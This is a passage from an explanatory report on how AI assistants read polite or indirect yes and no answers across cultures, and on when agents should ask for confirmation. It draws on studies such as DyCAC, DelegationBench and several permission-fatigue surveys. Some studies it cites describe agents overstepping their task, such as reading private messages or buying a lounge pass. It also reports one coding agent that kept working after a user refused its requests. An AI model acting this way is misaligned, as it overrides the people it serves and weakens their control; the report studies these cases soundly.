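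If that is right, the result may be too pessimistic about approvals, which don't require a user and an assistant to see the same ice skater in a set of triangles. GPT-5 also dates from 2025 and ran at a low reasoning setting, so a newer model might do better. But adapting should have been easier in this game, as in the earlier ones, than it is with a polite refusal.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes using simulated games to train models to adapt to a partner during a conversation, without any further change to their weights. Jones and colleagues report that the trained models, which were rewarded for both success and short messages, formed conventions with human listeners. However, the model was always the speaker in those games, whereas an assistant interpreting a user's yes or no is the listener.

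### A system that mixes countries

*Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents DyCAC, the nearest thing to a working mixture prior. DyCAC is designed to adapt a language model's replies to the other person's cultural style without extra training. Dai and colleagues object to systems that give each user one fixed culture, because many people have picked up habits from several.

DyCAC represents a country by its scores, from 0 to 100, on six dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. They include power distance, which is how far people accept unequal authority, and individualism. The system goes through the following steps at each turn:

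1. A language model summarizes the facts, the speaker's apparent state of mind and any cultural cues in the dialogue.
2. At the first turn, it picks a handful of countries that seem to fit. At later turns, it drops countries that fit the latest message badly and proposes replacements.
3. It scores each country twice, for how plausible it is that the speaker comes from there (the prior) and for how natural the message would be from someone who does (the fit).
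4. It multiplies the two scores, scales the results so that they add up to one, drops countries with very low weights and averages the profiles of the rest.
5. It blends this average with a direct estimate of the speaker's style on the same six dimensions.

In symbols, country i gets the weight

q_i = prior_i × fit_i / Σ_j (prior_j × fit_j)

and the final profile is

(1 − λ) × (weighted average of the country profiles) + λ × (observed style)

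where λ is the share that goes to the observed style. The profile then determines instructions for the reply. For a speaker with high power distance, for example, the model should phrase any push as a suggestion.

The weighting formula counts the same evidence twice, although it resembles the Bayesian calculation for groups A and B. A proper prior would come from something other than the message, such as the share of users from each country, but DyCAC's prior comes from a model that has already been given a summary of the dialogue. Suppose a message is three times as likely to come from one country as from another, and nothing else distinguishes them. Bayes' rule gives the first country 75%. If the model has already used the message to rate that country three times as plausible, multiplying by the fit gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The system therefore gives the label too high a probability,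 which caused most of the problems in the worked example.

Averaging the profiles also loses information. If a speaker is equally likely to come from a country with a power distance of 80 or one with 20, the average is 50. DyCAC classes that as medium and prompts the model to be "polite and respectful without sounding stiff", which may suit neither possibility. The mixture of groups A and B also produces an average, but it keeps both possibilities and their weights, so a few replies can distinguish between them. DyCAC passes on the averaged profile and the list of countries, then scores the countries again at the next turn.

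### How much the mixture adds

Dai and colleagues compared DyCAC with a version that used only the country with the highest weight. They ran both on CEDAR, a benchmark in seven languages where a model reads a short story, sometimes with a picture, and chooses one of 14 emotions. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model and type of question | Base model alone | Single country | Mixture plus observed style |
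|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, text and image | 30.0 | 35.0 | 37.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, text only | 31.4 | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, text and image | 31.5 | 36.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, text only | 37.1 | 40.8 | 41.8 |

The mixture did better every time, but the single-country version achieved between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the mixture's gain over the base model. The smallest difference, half a percentage point on 2,800 questions, could easily be chance. The mixture also uses the speaker's observed style, which the single-country version leaves out, so any real advantage could come from paying attention to the individual rather than from mixing countries.

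The table also doesn't show how much damage a wrong label does, because the single-country version of DyCAC chooses whichever country best fits the dialogue. In the worked example, by contrast, the system began with a label that turned out to be wrong and couldn't revise it.

CEDAR couldn't have answered that question anyway, because its correct answers are the emotions typical of the culture associated with each language. A system that always predicted the group's usual reaction would score perfectly. None of the questions is about a person who differs from the group, which is when individual evidence is supposed to override the prior.

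The other benchmark, SOTOPIA, has AI characters pursue goals such as striking a bargain or keeping a secret. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, DyCAC raised the overall score from 3.56 to 3.80. Removing the cultural component lowered the score to 3.61, and removing the memory component lowered it to 3.65, so culture alone doesn't explain the gain.

No people took part in these conversations. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the other character, and GPT-4o scored qualities such as believability and respect for social rules. GPT-4o was one of the five models that did no better than non-Iranians on taarof in English, so it may not be a reliable judge of how well someone handles unfamiliar etiquette. It may also have given higher scores to conversations that resembled its own.

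The Hofstede scores are a weak basis for reading refusals. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the scores describe whole countries or regions and miss subcultures. More fundamentally, they describe values, such as how far people accept hierarchy. A country's power distance score doesn't show how often people there say "we'll see" when they mean no, and two countries with identical scores could use the phrase in opposite ways.

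DyCAC's highest-weighted country also changes too often to represent a speaker's background. It changed more than twice in 70.4% of the SOTOPIA conversations. In one of them, a prisoner's dilemma, the other character first talked about one prisoner going free, and DyCAC gave more weight to individualist profiles like that of the United States. Later the talk turned to sticking together, and the profile became collectivist, although the character had changed only its bargaining position and not its nationality.

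Dai and colleagues see these shifts as a strength, and DyCAC improved scores more in the conversations that had many of them (by 0.086, against 0.049 in the rest). Such shifts seem reasonable for choosing a tone, but they would be alarming for reading refusals. If the leading country kept switching between a country like group A and one like group B, the same "we'll see" from the same person could go from a probable refusal to a probable non-refusal and back within a single conversation.

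DyCAC also differs from partial pooling in that its λ is constant, so the average of the country profiles keeps the same share of the final result at the fiftieth turn as at the first. In the Beta formula, the group's share shrinks as the user's own replies accumulate. This difference matters most for a long-standing user. DyCAC can move her to countries that fit her better, but if she resembles none of them, her own evidence never fully overrides their profiles.

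## The case for asking instead of inferring

An assistant that interprets a user's answer from group conventions, the user's past behavior or both is still guessing, and it can often ask instead. If a user responds to "Shall I send the contract?" with "If you like", the assistant can ask, "Do you want me to email it to the supplier today?" Supporters of asking argue that when a mistake would cause serious problems and a question takes little effort to answer, the assistant should ask even if its guess is probably right.

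### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that "If you like" is a refusal, and 1 − p the probability that it is an approval. Suppose that sending the contract after a refusal and holding it back after an approval each carry a loss of 4, while asking carries a loss of 1. Only the proportions matter. If the question always gets a clear answer, the expected loss is 4p for sending, 4(1 − p) for holding back and 1 for asking.

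| Probability of a refusal | Act | Hold back | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 1 | Act |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.74 | 2.96 | 1.04 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 1 | Hold back |

The assistant should act when p is below 0.25, hold back when it is above 0.75, and ask in between.

Suppose the refusal rates are again 80% in group A and 20% in group B, as for "we'll see" in the previous section. An assistant that knew its user's group would hold back if she belonged to A and act if she belonged to B. But the assistant has only a cue. If the cue is right 90% of the time, p for someone who appears to belong to A is 0.74, as before, and asking is again best. The cue has to be right about 92% of the time before it changes the action. Even a perfect cue wouldn't gain much, because holding back at p = 0.8 has an average loss of 0.8, only 0.2 less than asking.

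More generally, if acting against a refusal costs C_a, holding back against an approval costs C_h and a question costs q, the assistant should ask when

q / C_a < p < 1 − q / C_h

Suppose the supplier will treat the contract as binding, and acting against a refusal means a loss of 100. The assistant may then act only when p is below 0.01. Even if it knew that the user belonged to group B, p would still be 0.20. It would need 99 known approvals in a row to get p below 0.01 from her own record, under the simple counting rule from earlier (refusals plus one, divided by replies plus two). So for an action like this, it hardly matters whether the assistant starts from group conventions or individual habits, since neither can justify sending the contract without asking.

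Conventions still matter for small decisions. If a mistake in either direction is less than twice as bad as interrupting the user with a question, asking is never worthwhile and the assistant has to go by its best guess. Archiving a newsletter is probably such a case.

The calculation is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language model agents. The agent estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates the answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the burden of asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of these tasks involved permission, though, and booking a flight the user has turned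 down is a more serious mistake than recommending the wrong one.

Many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold isn't guaranteed to be best when other features of the action vary. A system that asks whenever it is less than 80% sure would ask too many questions about newsletters and too few about contracts.

### Whether agents ask

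The rule is useful only if agents apply it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The core of the benchmark is 48 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, or who would see the result.

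The models responded most to whether the user had requested the action. When the instruction no longer asked for it, they acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Depending on the model, they acted 17 to 63 points less often when the action was made irreversible and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were raised. These two ranges are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

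Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, yet it acted equally often in both halves of all twelve pairs that varied the stakes. Such a model can't follow a rule that makes the threshold for acting depend on the stakes. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models, although its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Agreement with people's labels is therefore poor evidence that a model asks for the right reasons. The labels came from three computer science students who agreed with one another only moderately.

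More worryingly, every model asked less often when it had to do the tasks with simulated tools instead of judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in 4.2% of its runs with tools. Pochampally can't say why, because the two tests differed in several ways. In the tool test, for example, the model didn't see the proposed action and the instructions never mentioned permission.

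Given a written policy, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. Those cases were simpler, but the result suggests that a developer should spell out when the agent must ask rather than rely on the model to judge when a question is worthwhile.

### Questions wear people out

The penalty for asking a question also won't always be 1. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies agents with a limited budget of interruptions, sets a higher penalty for questions that are hard to read or have little justification. Confirmations count against the same budget as other questions.

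In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

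These are self-reports, so people may pay less attention than they say. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, a coding agent. Those users may be fatigued, or most of the requests may be reasonable.

The warning that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference also applies when an assistant adapts to one user. If it treats every click on "allow" as evidence of what she wants, it will learn partly from clicks she made because she was tired.

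Some people stop answering permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and finds automatic approval in 80 of them. Some users had switched to a mode that allows everything to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where thirty experts discussed such problems. They expect that asking for explicit consent to every decision would fail as cookie banners have, by teaching people to click without reading. They leave open how often an agent should ask.

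An agent can avoid some questions by looking for the answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long it should look before asking a person. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if the penalty is 8. An assistant that receives an unclear reply could similarly check whether the user has already signed the contract or told a colleague the deal is off.

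An AI system that asks can also skip questions whose answers wouldn't change anything. *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) describes a system that helps people reply to messages in Chinese or Japanese. Zhong and Hachisuka argue that asking about every missing detail is a burden. Their system labels each relevant fact as observed, inferred or unknown, and asks at most one question, only when the answer could materially change the reply. It doesn't infer the right reply from a cultural label.

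Nine native Chinese speakers ranked PragAlign's replies first 51% of the time, compared with 33% for a system that had a general instruction about relationship, channel and tone, and 16% for one with no extra help. Three native Japanese speakers showed no significant preference overall. The participants judged finished replies and didn't answer any questions themselves, so the study doesn't measure how burdensome answering them would be.

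By the same test, the assistant doesn't need to ask about "I'll think about it" today if the user could only be refusing or still undecided, because the contract stays unsent either way.

### When the answer is a polite yes

The rule also assumes that the user will answer the question clearly and honestly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. In it, 113 people who lived in the United States and didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

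One group had to allow or deny every action, and its members approved the seven that went too far 40% of the time. A second group decided only on actions that a model passed to them, which included all seven, and approved those seven 46% of the time. People in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far.

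Fatigue doesn't explain this well. The first group answered the most prompts, 18 each, and approved the smallest share. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, and the simulation may have been too short to tire anyone. The groups were also small, and the comparison isn't fully random because Yan assigned some later participants only to the third group.

Not all these approvals were mistakes, either. Yan counted an action as going too far if the assigned task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant liked the idea. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. Some people may have wanted the lounge pass, especially since nobody was spending real money. The experiment shows that plain descriptions and a chance to say no don't keep an agent within its task, but it doesn't show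 how many people said yes when they meant no.

There is reason to expect that some users will say yes to a direct question without meaning it. Survey researchers use the word acquiescence for a tendency to agree whatever the question is. A user who has already refused indirectly may also take a follow-up question as a sign that the assistant hasn't accepted her refusal, and give in.

Let e be the probability that someone who is refusing still answers the follow-up with a clear yes. In the first example, the expected loss from asking then rises from 1 to 1 + 4pe, because the assistant sometimes acts against a refusal. At p = 0.5, the loss is 1 + 2e, compared with 2 for guessing, so asking is still better as long as fewer than half of those who are refusing say yes.

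The result changes when acting against a refusal costs 100. At p = 0.5, asking and then believing the answer costs 1 + 50e, while holding back costs 2, so asking is better only if e is below 2%. In Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire, the unenthusiastic yes appeared roughly once in every 30 scenes for the Japanese participants and once in every 40 for the Americans. An error rate of about 3% would be too high. However, an attentive listener might have noticed the lack of enthusiasm, and nobody in those scenes was answering a machine.

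A single yes may therefore not be enough for the highest-stakes actions, where the argument for asking seemed strongest. Jenkins and colleagues suggest requiring authentication for highly sensitive decisions instead of a yes/no prompt. A password identifies the person agreeing but doesn't show that she wants the action. People are probably less likely to type one just to be polite, though.

Nobody seems to have compared how often people in different countries say yes to an agent without meaning it. All of Yan's participants lived in one country. Salerno and colleagues surveyed people in Sweden, Brazil and elsewhere, but didn't design the study to compare them. If the rate varies by country, an assistant would need to know something about the user's conventions to decide how much to trust a yes. Asking would then reduce the assistant's dependence on conventions but not remove it.

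### How to word a confirmation

Good wording can make a clear answer more likely. The question should name the action and its effect, which the Cincinnati agent never did before it took "continué" as approval. Many current agents do this poorly. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a script. A user who approves the command also approves whatever code the script contains.

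The question should also be one that a plain yes can answer. In 227 of Pochampally's runs that ended with a question, the reply was always "Yes, go ahead with that action." After a simple request for permission, the agent went on to act in 117 of 120 cases. It acted after 75% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, 65% of those that offered an alternative, and only 33% of those about timing. Most of the agents that held back were not ignoring the user, since "yes" doesn't answer a question like "Now or on Monday?"

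Negative questions cause a different problem. In the model answers that Huang and colleagues collected, the opening yes or no conflicted with the rest of the sentence far more often after negative questions than after plain ones. When they had stronger models check these conflicts, the checks confirmed almost all of those after negative questions but only about half of those after plain questions, so the rate for plain questions may be too high.

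Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence, or using options that each state a complete proposition. The models' choices between such options were much more stable when the question was negative. For an assistant, this could mean buttons labeled "Send the contract" and "Keep it as a draft" instead of "Yes" and "No". A user who feels awkward saying no might also find it easier to choose the draft, though the experiment didn't test that.

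The examples below are invented.

| Wording to avoid | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay to proceed?" | It doesn't name the action | "Shall I email the signed contract to the supplier?" |
| "You don't want me to wait, do you?" | "Yes" and "no" are both ambiguous, and the question pushes for one answer | "Shall I send it today?" |
| "Shall I send it now or on Monday, and to which address?" | A plain yes answers neither part | Ask for the address, then for approval |
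| "I'll send it at five unless you object." | The assistant would take silence as consent | "I'll keep it as a draft until you tell me to send it." |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating silence similarly. If the user doesn't respond, the agent should pause instead of proceeding, and the prompt should make this clear. The guide also recommends letting the user approve, reject or modify the action, and showing her how easily she could undo it. The option to modify lets her object to part of a proposal without rejecting all of it.

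Even a clear no can be misunderstood. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he felt it had found a way around his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if a user rejects an email to a supplier, the assistant might ask whether to avoid contacting the supplier at all before it offers to send a letter.

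*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest approach to ambiguous approval. Its system counts a confirmation only if the user explicitly approves the displayed action and its consequences as they currently stand. A user who confirms a purchase at $80 would have to confirm again if the price rose to $120, unless she had already set a limit that covered it. This keeps the system from acting on an old or vague yes, but it means the user has to answer another question.

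## How much people differ within a group compared with between groups

An assistant can ask what a user means before it does anything serious, but it has to guess on decisions too small to justify a question. How well it can guess from a user's language or background depends on how similarly people who share that language or background say yes and no. If nearly everyone in a community uses "I'll think about it" to refuse, that convention is almost all the assistant needs to know, but it is hardly worth knowing if people there differ from each other about as much as they differ from outsiders. Much of the dispute between supporters of group conventions and supporters of individual learning is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

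### How far knowing the group can help

Let Y be some habit that varies between people, such as how often a person means no by "I'll think about it", and let G be the person's group. The total variance of Y has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)]

The total variance is the variance between the groups' averages plus the average variance within groups. The between-group share, η², is the variance between the groups' averages divided by the total variance.

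Without any information about a person, a system's best prediction is the overall average, which gives an average squared error of Var(Y). If the system is also given the person's group, it can predict the group's average instead, and the error falls to the within-group variance. Using the group therefore reduces the average squared error by a fraction of at most η², and by less if the system sometimes picks the wrong group or estimates the group's average poorly.

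| Between-group share | Squared error, if it was 100 | Typical error, if it was 10 | People who use the phrase to refuse, in two communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9.5 | 66% and 34% |
| 60% | 40 | 6.3 | 89% and 11% |

The last column assumes that the two communities are the same size, that 50% of people overall use the phrase to refuse, and that each person always uses it the same way. Matsumoto, Grissom and Dinnel (2001), in *Do Between-Culture Differences Really Mean That People Are Different?*, use the same 66% and 34% to warn that a share of 10% sounds less important than it is. At those percentages, almost twice as many people have the habit in one community as in the other.

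Whether 10% is enough depends on the decision. With the penalties from the first example in the previous section, the assistant should ask at 66% or 34%, just as it should if it knows nothing about the user. Knowing the group would change that decision only if the group accounted for more than a quarter of the variance. But if the matter is too minor to ask about, knowing the group raises the assistant's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 66%.

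The assumptions in the partial pooling example put the between-group share far above 10%. If groups A and B are the same size, the share is 86%, or 63% with the wider priors. This is one reason the group looked so useful in that example.

### Indirectness in Korea and the United States

In 1997, the psychologist Thomas Holtgraves published a questionnaire about how indirectly people speak and how much they look for indirect meanings in what others say. Koreans scored higher than Americans on both. Individuals with high scores were also more likely to understand certain indirect meanings, and understood them more quickly.

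Later studies conflict on whether the two countries differ. Merkin, in *Cross-cultural communication patterns*, surveyed students in both countries and again found the Koreans more indirect. Berrios, Hu and Vaid (2025), in *Choosing One's Words*, gave Holtgraves's questionnaire to 56 native English speakers and 32 native Korean speakers at a university in Texas and found no overall difference. Their test result implies that first language accounted for about 0.3% of the variance between people.

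With only 88 participants, the Texas study could have missed a moderate difference. The Koreans had also spent an average of 4.4 years in the United States and answered in English, which Berrios and colleagues think may have made them respond more like the Americans. If so, being Korean predicts a person's responses better if they live in Seoul than if they moved to Texas four years ago.

In *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values*, Gudykunst, Matsumoto and colleagues (1996) compared how much country and individual characteristics explain the way people communicate. They asked 753 students in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Australia about eight aspects of how they communicate, how far they saw themselves as independent individuals or as members of groups, and which values mattered to them. The table shows how much of the variance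 in communication each factor accounted for.

| Aspect of communication | Country | Self-conception | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring what others mean | 3% | 16% | 8% |
| Sensitivity to others | 3% | 33% | 10% |
| Using indirect messages | not significant | 13% | 1% |
| Being dramatic | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Following one's feelings | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| Openness | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Precision | 1% | 31% | 13% |
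| Positive view of silence | 12% | 5% | 2% |

For indirect messages, which are closest to this report's subject, the published averages and standard deviations imply that country accounted for about 1.5% of the variance. A randomly chosen Korean student would be more indirect than a randomly chosen American student about 58% of the time. Between a Japanese and an American student, either would be about equally likely to be the more indirect.

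Silence is the exception. The American and Australian students viewed it more favourably than the Japanese and Korean students did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Gudykunst and colleagues suggest that people in Japan and Korea may use silence a lot without liking it, because it often conveys something negative.

These results count against inferring directness from nationality, but the study's design favours self-conception in the comparison. The students described both themselves and their communication on the same questionnaire, so a student who tends to agree with statements would score high on both. An assistant also can't see how a user thinks of herself, only her replies, which the study didn't collect.

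The study may also understate the differences between countries. The researchers don't think their samples represent the four cultures, and Japanese students scored almost the same as American students on both kinds of self-conception. The analysis also kept only the communication questions that formed a common pattern across all four countries, about half of the 158. Gudykunst and colleagues expect most of the dropped questions to form patterns specific to one country, and these questions are likely to reflect local conventions.

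### The same people at work and elsewhere

*Conversing Across Cultures* (Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues, 2003) found that the difference between Americans and East Asians depends on the setting. In one experiment, 82 European American and 137 East Asian students at an American university completed a version of Holtgraves's questionnaire. Some answered about a person they knew only from work, and others about someone they knew only outside work.

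| Average indirectness, on a seven-point scale | At work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 2.94 | 3.72 |
| East Asians | 3.74 | 3.61 |

The Americans reported being much more direct at work than outside it, while the East Asians showed no significant change. The Americans' shift between settings (0.78) was about as large as the gap between the two groups at work (0.80). If half of each group answered about work, background accounted for roughly 9% of the variance in those answers and almost none in the answers about settings outside work. An assistant that adjusts for an American user's background when reading her work messages might have no reason to do so when helping her plan a dinner. Nobody knows whether talking to an assistant is more like talking at work or outside it.

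In another experiment, 151 employees of two American companies in Thailand, all fluent in Thai and English, completed the questionnaire in one of the two languages, assigned at random. Those who answered in English reported being more direct at work than outside it, as the Americans had, but those who answered in Thai did not. Only 54% of the English questionnaires came back, compared with 83% of the Thai ones, so the two sets of respondents may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that some of the variation between groups can also occur within one person.

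Only one of the four experiments tested how people interpret an indirect message, which is what an assistant has to do. American, Chinese and Korean business students read a polite summary of a poor evaluation and guessed the original ratings. The true average was 3.14 out of 9, but every group guessed about 6, and the differences between Americans and East Asians were not significant. An American had written the summary, so translation may have hidden a real difference, but the polite wording misled all three groups by much more than their guesses differed from each other.

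### Refusals and requests

Counts from Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in refusals lies between groups. If no one used avoidance more than once in a scene, about 36% of the Japanese refusals and 13% of the American ones contained it. Although the Japanese rate is almost three times the American one, nationality accounts for only about 7% of the variance in whether a refusal contained avoidance. For direct refusals, it accounts for about 4%. These figures aren't comparable with the shares for people's general habits, because single refusals vary even when the same person writes them.

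We also can't tell from the averages how much individuals differed. The Japanese average of 4.3 could mean that almost everyone used avoidance in about four scenes, or that some people used it constantly and others never did. A group prior would be much more useful in the first case.

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write emails to a boss, including one type in which the writer refuses a task. Without AI help, the Japanese emails contained more apologies and other polite or indirect wording than the American ones. However, the researchers chose scenarios that brought out the contrast between direct and indirect drafts, and the 2003 experiments already gave reason to expect a large gap in refusals to a boss. The comparison also shows only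 how people soften a refusal, not whether a reader could mistake it for a yes.

Groups that share a language can still have different habits. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Bresnahan and others in which Chinese people in Singapore refused more directly than Chinese people in Taiwan, but were also more willing to comply with friends' requests. The two groups differed in both how often they refused and how they refused, which are separate terms in Bayes' rule.

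There is also some evidence of how much speakers of one language vary when they talk to an assistant. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, analysed conversations between 30 native English speakers and a cooking assistant that a human was secretly operating. They sorted the speakers into four styles:

| Style | People | Typical message |
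|---|---|---|
| Hyper-polite | 1 | "I'm ready for the next step" |
| Polite and engaged | 7 | "Thanks, next step please" |
| Engagement-seeking | 6 | "Do I need to remove the zest?" |
| Hyper-efficient | 16 | "next" |

Some of these people would probably answer "Shall I send it?" with "yes" and others with "That would be lovely, thank you". "I suppose so" would then mean something different coming from the first group than from the second. But the study mostly covered requests and thanks, and its sorting method would have produced four groups even if the speakers had varied gradually. Some of the variation may also be between countries, since the participants came from both Britain and the United States.

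### What questionnaires and written role-plays miss

People rating their own directness often compare themselves with the people around them. A Japanese student who calls herself direct may mean that she is direct for someone in Japan. If she and an American both choose 5 out of 7, the questionnaire shows no difference between them, even if she only hints at things that he would say outright. This would make countries look more alike than they are.

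The questions are also too general. An item such as "I communicate in an indirect fashion" measures a tendency, but an assistant needs to know what a particular phrase means. If two communities were equally indirect on average but used "we'll see" to mean opposite things, a questionnaire about directness would show no difference between them.

Written role-plays come closer to real conversation because people write actual refusals. But nobody repeats the offer, so a ritual refusal looks the same as a final one, and the writer has no reason to worry about a real person's reaction. Tone and hesitation are also missing, which matters less for a text-based assistant than for one that listens.

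When people in the same group give different answers, part of the difference may come from lasting habits and part from mood, topic or a misread question. This is a bigger problem for supporters of individual learning, because an assistant can learn only the lasting part from a user's record. To judge how much it could learn, researchers would need to divide the variance in replies into three parts: between groups, between people in the same group, and between one person's own replies.

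For example, suppose the two groups from the partial pooling example are the same size, and the assistant is predicting whether a single "we'll see" is a refusal.

| Average refusal rates | Between groups | Between people in a group | Between one person's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 36% | 6% | 58% |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 9% | 90% |

In both rows, the group prior counts for as much as ten of the user's own replies. In the second row, both the group and a long record of the user's replies are nearly useless, because almost everyone says "we'll see" both when refusing and when undecided. A small between-group share is therefore a reason not to rely on the group, but it doesn't guarantee that adapting to the individual will work. When neither helps, the assistant would do better to look at the topic and the stakes, or to ask.

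### What the group adds once the individual is known

Inferring an individual's characteristics from a group's average is the ecological fallacy. The Korean students in the survey were slightly more indirect than the American students on average, but that doesn't mean a particular Korean user is indirect. A group prior avoids the fallacy if it includes the spread as well as the average. For example, it is reasonable to conclude from the survey that a randomly chosen Korean user has a 58% chance of being more indirect than a randomly chosen American user.

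Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps predict a person's judgments when some of their earlier judgments are known. They used about 112,000 judgments in which 5,002 Americans rated whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each person. A second version added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random, to check whether any improvement came from the groups or just from a bigger model.

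The real groups did not significantly improve on either alternative. For men, the three versions scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. For women, they scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since it used a small language model from 2019. It also provides little evidence about new users, because each person had supplied at least 20 judgments (about 22 on average), and the models trained on roughly three-quarters of them. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group attributes "can help predict individual decisions, i.e., as base rates or priors". Both this point and the experiment's result are consistent with partial pooling.

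The result applies only loosely to approvals. Whether a comment is toxic is a matter of opinion, and people can understand each other without agreeing on it. All the participants lived in the United States, and no group shared a language or national background that set it apart. Someone who favours starting from a user's language could accept the result and still argue that gender and education were never good guides to what "I'll think about it" means.

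### Rules and tendencies

Group membership can predict how people use grammar much better than it predicts how direct they are. Suppose that 95% of speakers of one language who answer "yes" to "Don't you want it?" mean "I want it", compared with 5% of speakers of another. Language would then account for 81% of the variance in what "yes" means, and an assistant that knew only the user's language would interpret 95% of these answers correctly.

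Lewis's account of conventions helps to explain why people might agree so closely on such a rule. A German who said "doch" when she meant to agree with a negative statement would confuse her listeners, so she has good reason to follow the rule. People can vary a lot in directness, because someone who is blunter than her neighbours may annoy them, but they still understand her.

Even for grammar, the prior should apply to a particular construction, not a whole language. English speakers who disagree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no", so the 95% prior would be far too high for that question.

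Taarof seems to fall in between. If native Persian speakers and people with no Iranian background are equally common, the gap between the two groups on TaarofBench implies that background accounts for about 17% of the variance in single responses. That is more than in the refusal questionnaire, but the benchmark leaves out the forms of taarof that Iranians disagree about, so the share for everyday etiquette is probably lower.

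Using "I'll think about it" to mean no is probably closer to a tendency than a rule. German speakers need "doch" for only one kind of answer to a negative question, but undecided people still need a way to say they want to think. As long as some of them use this phrase, it can't be a reliable sign of refusal, however often others in the community use it to refuse politely.

An assistant should therefore set the strength of its prior separately for each expression. For example, it could give a language's rule for answering negative questions as much weight as a hundred of the user's own replies, but give the group's usual meaning of "I'll think about it" only as much weight as two. The British and American ratings of intensifiers also support this approach.

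## Whether a system can tell which conventions a multilingual user follows

Even with a careful prior for each expression, an assistant has to decide whose conventions to apply, which is hardest when the user speaks more than one language. A woman who grew up in Osaka, works in Berlin and writes to her assistant in English has a name, a locale setting and a language that each point to a different country.

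### From a cue to the meaning of a reply

To interpret a reply from a cue, a system has to identify the user's group, predict which convention she follows as a member of that group, and read her reply by that convention. People often merge these steps, as in "she's Japanese, so that's a no", but each can go wrong separately.

Write c for the cue, G for the group, V for the convention, w for the reply and R for "this reply is a refusal". Then

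P(R | w, c) = Σ_V Σ_G P(R | w, V) × P(V | G) × P(G | c)

This example uses invented numbers, all for users who have just said "I'll think about it". Everyone follows either a polite convention, under which the phrase is a refusal 80% of the time, or a literal one, under which it is a refusal 20% of the time. In one group, 70% of people follow the polite convention, compared with 20% of everyone else. The system sees a cue, such as a name. The group includes 90% of users with the cue and 10% of users without it.

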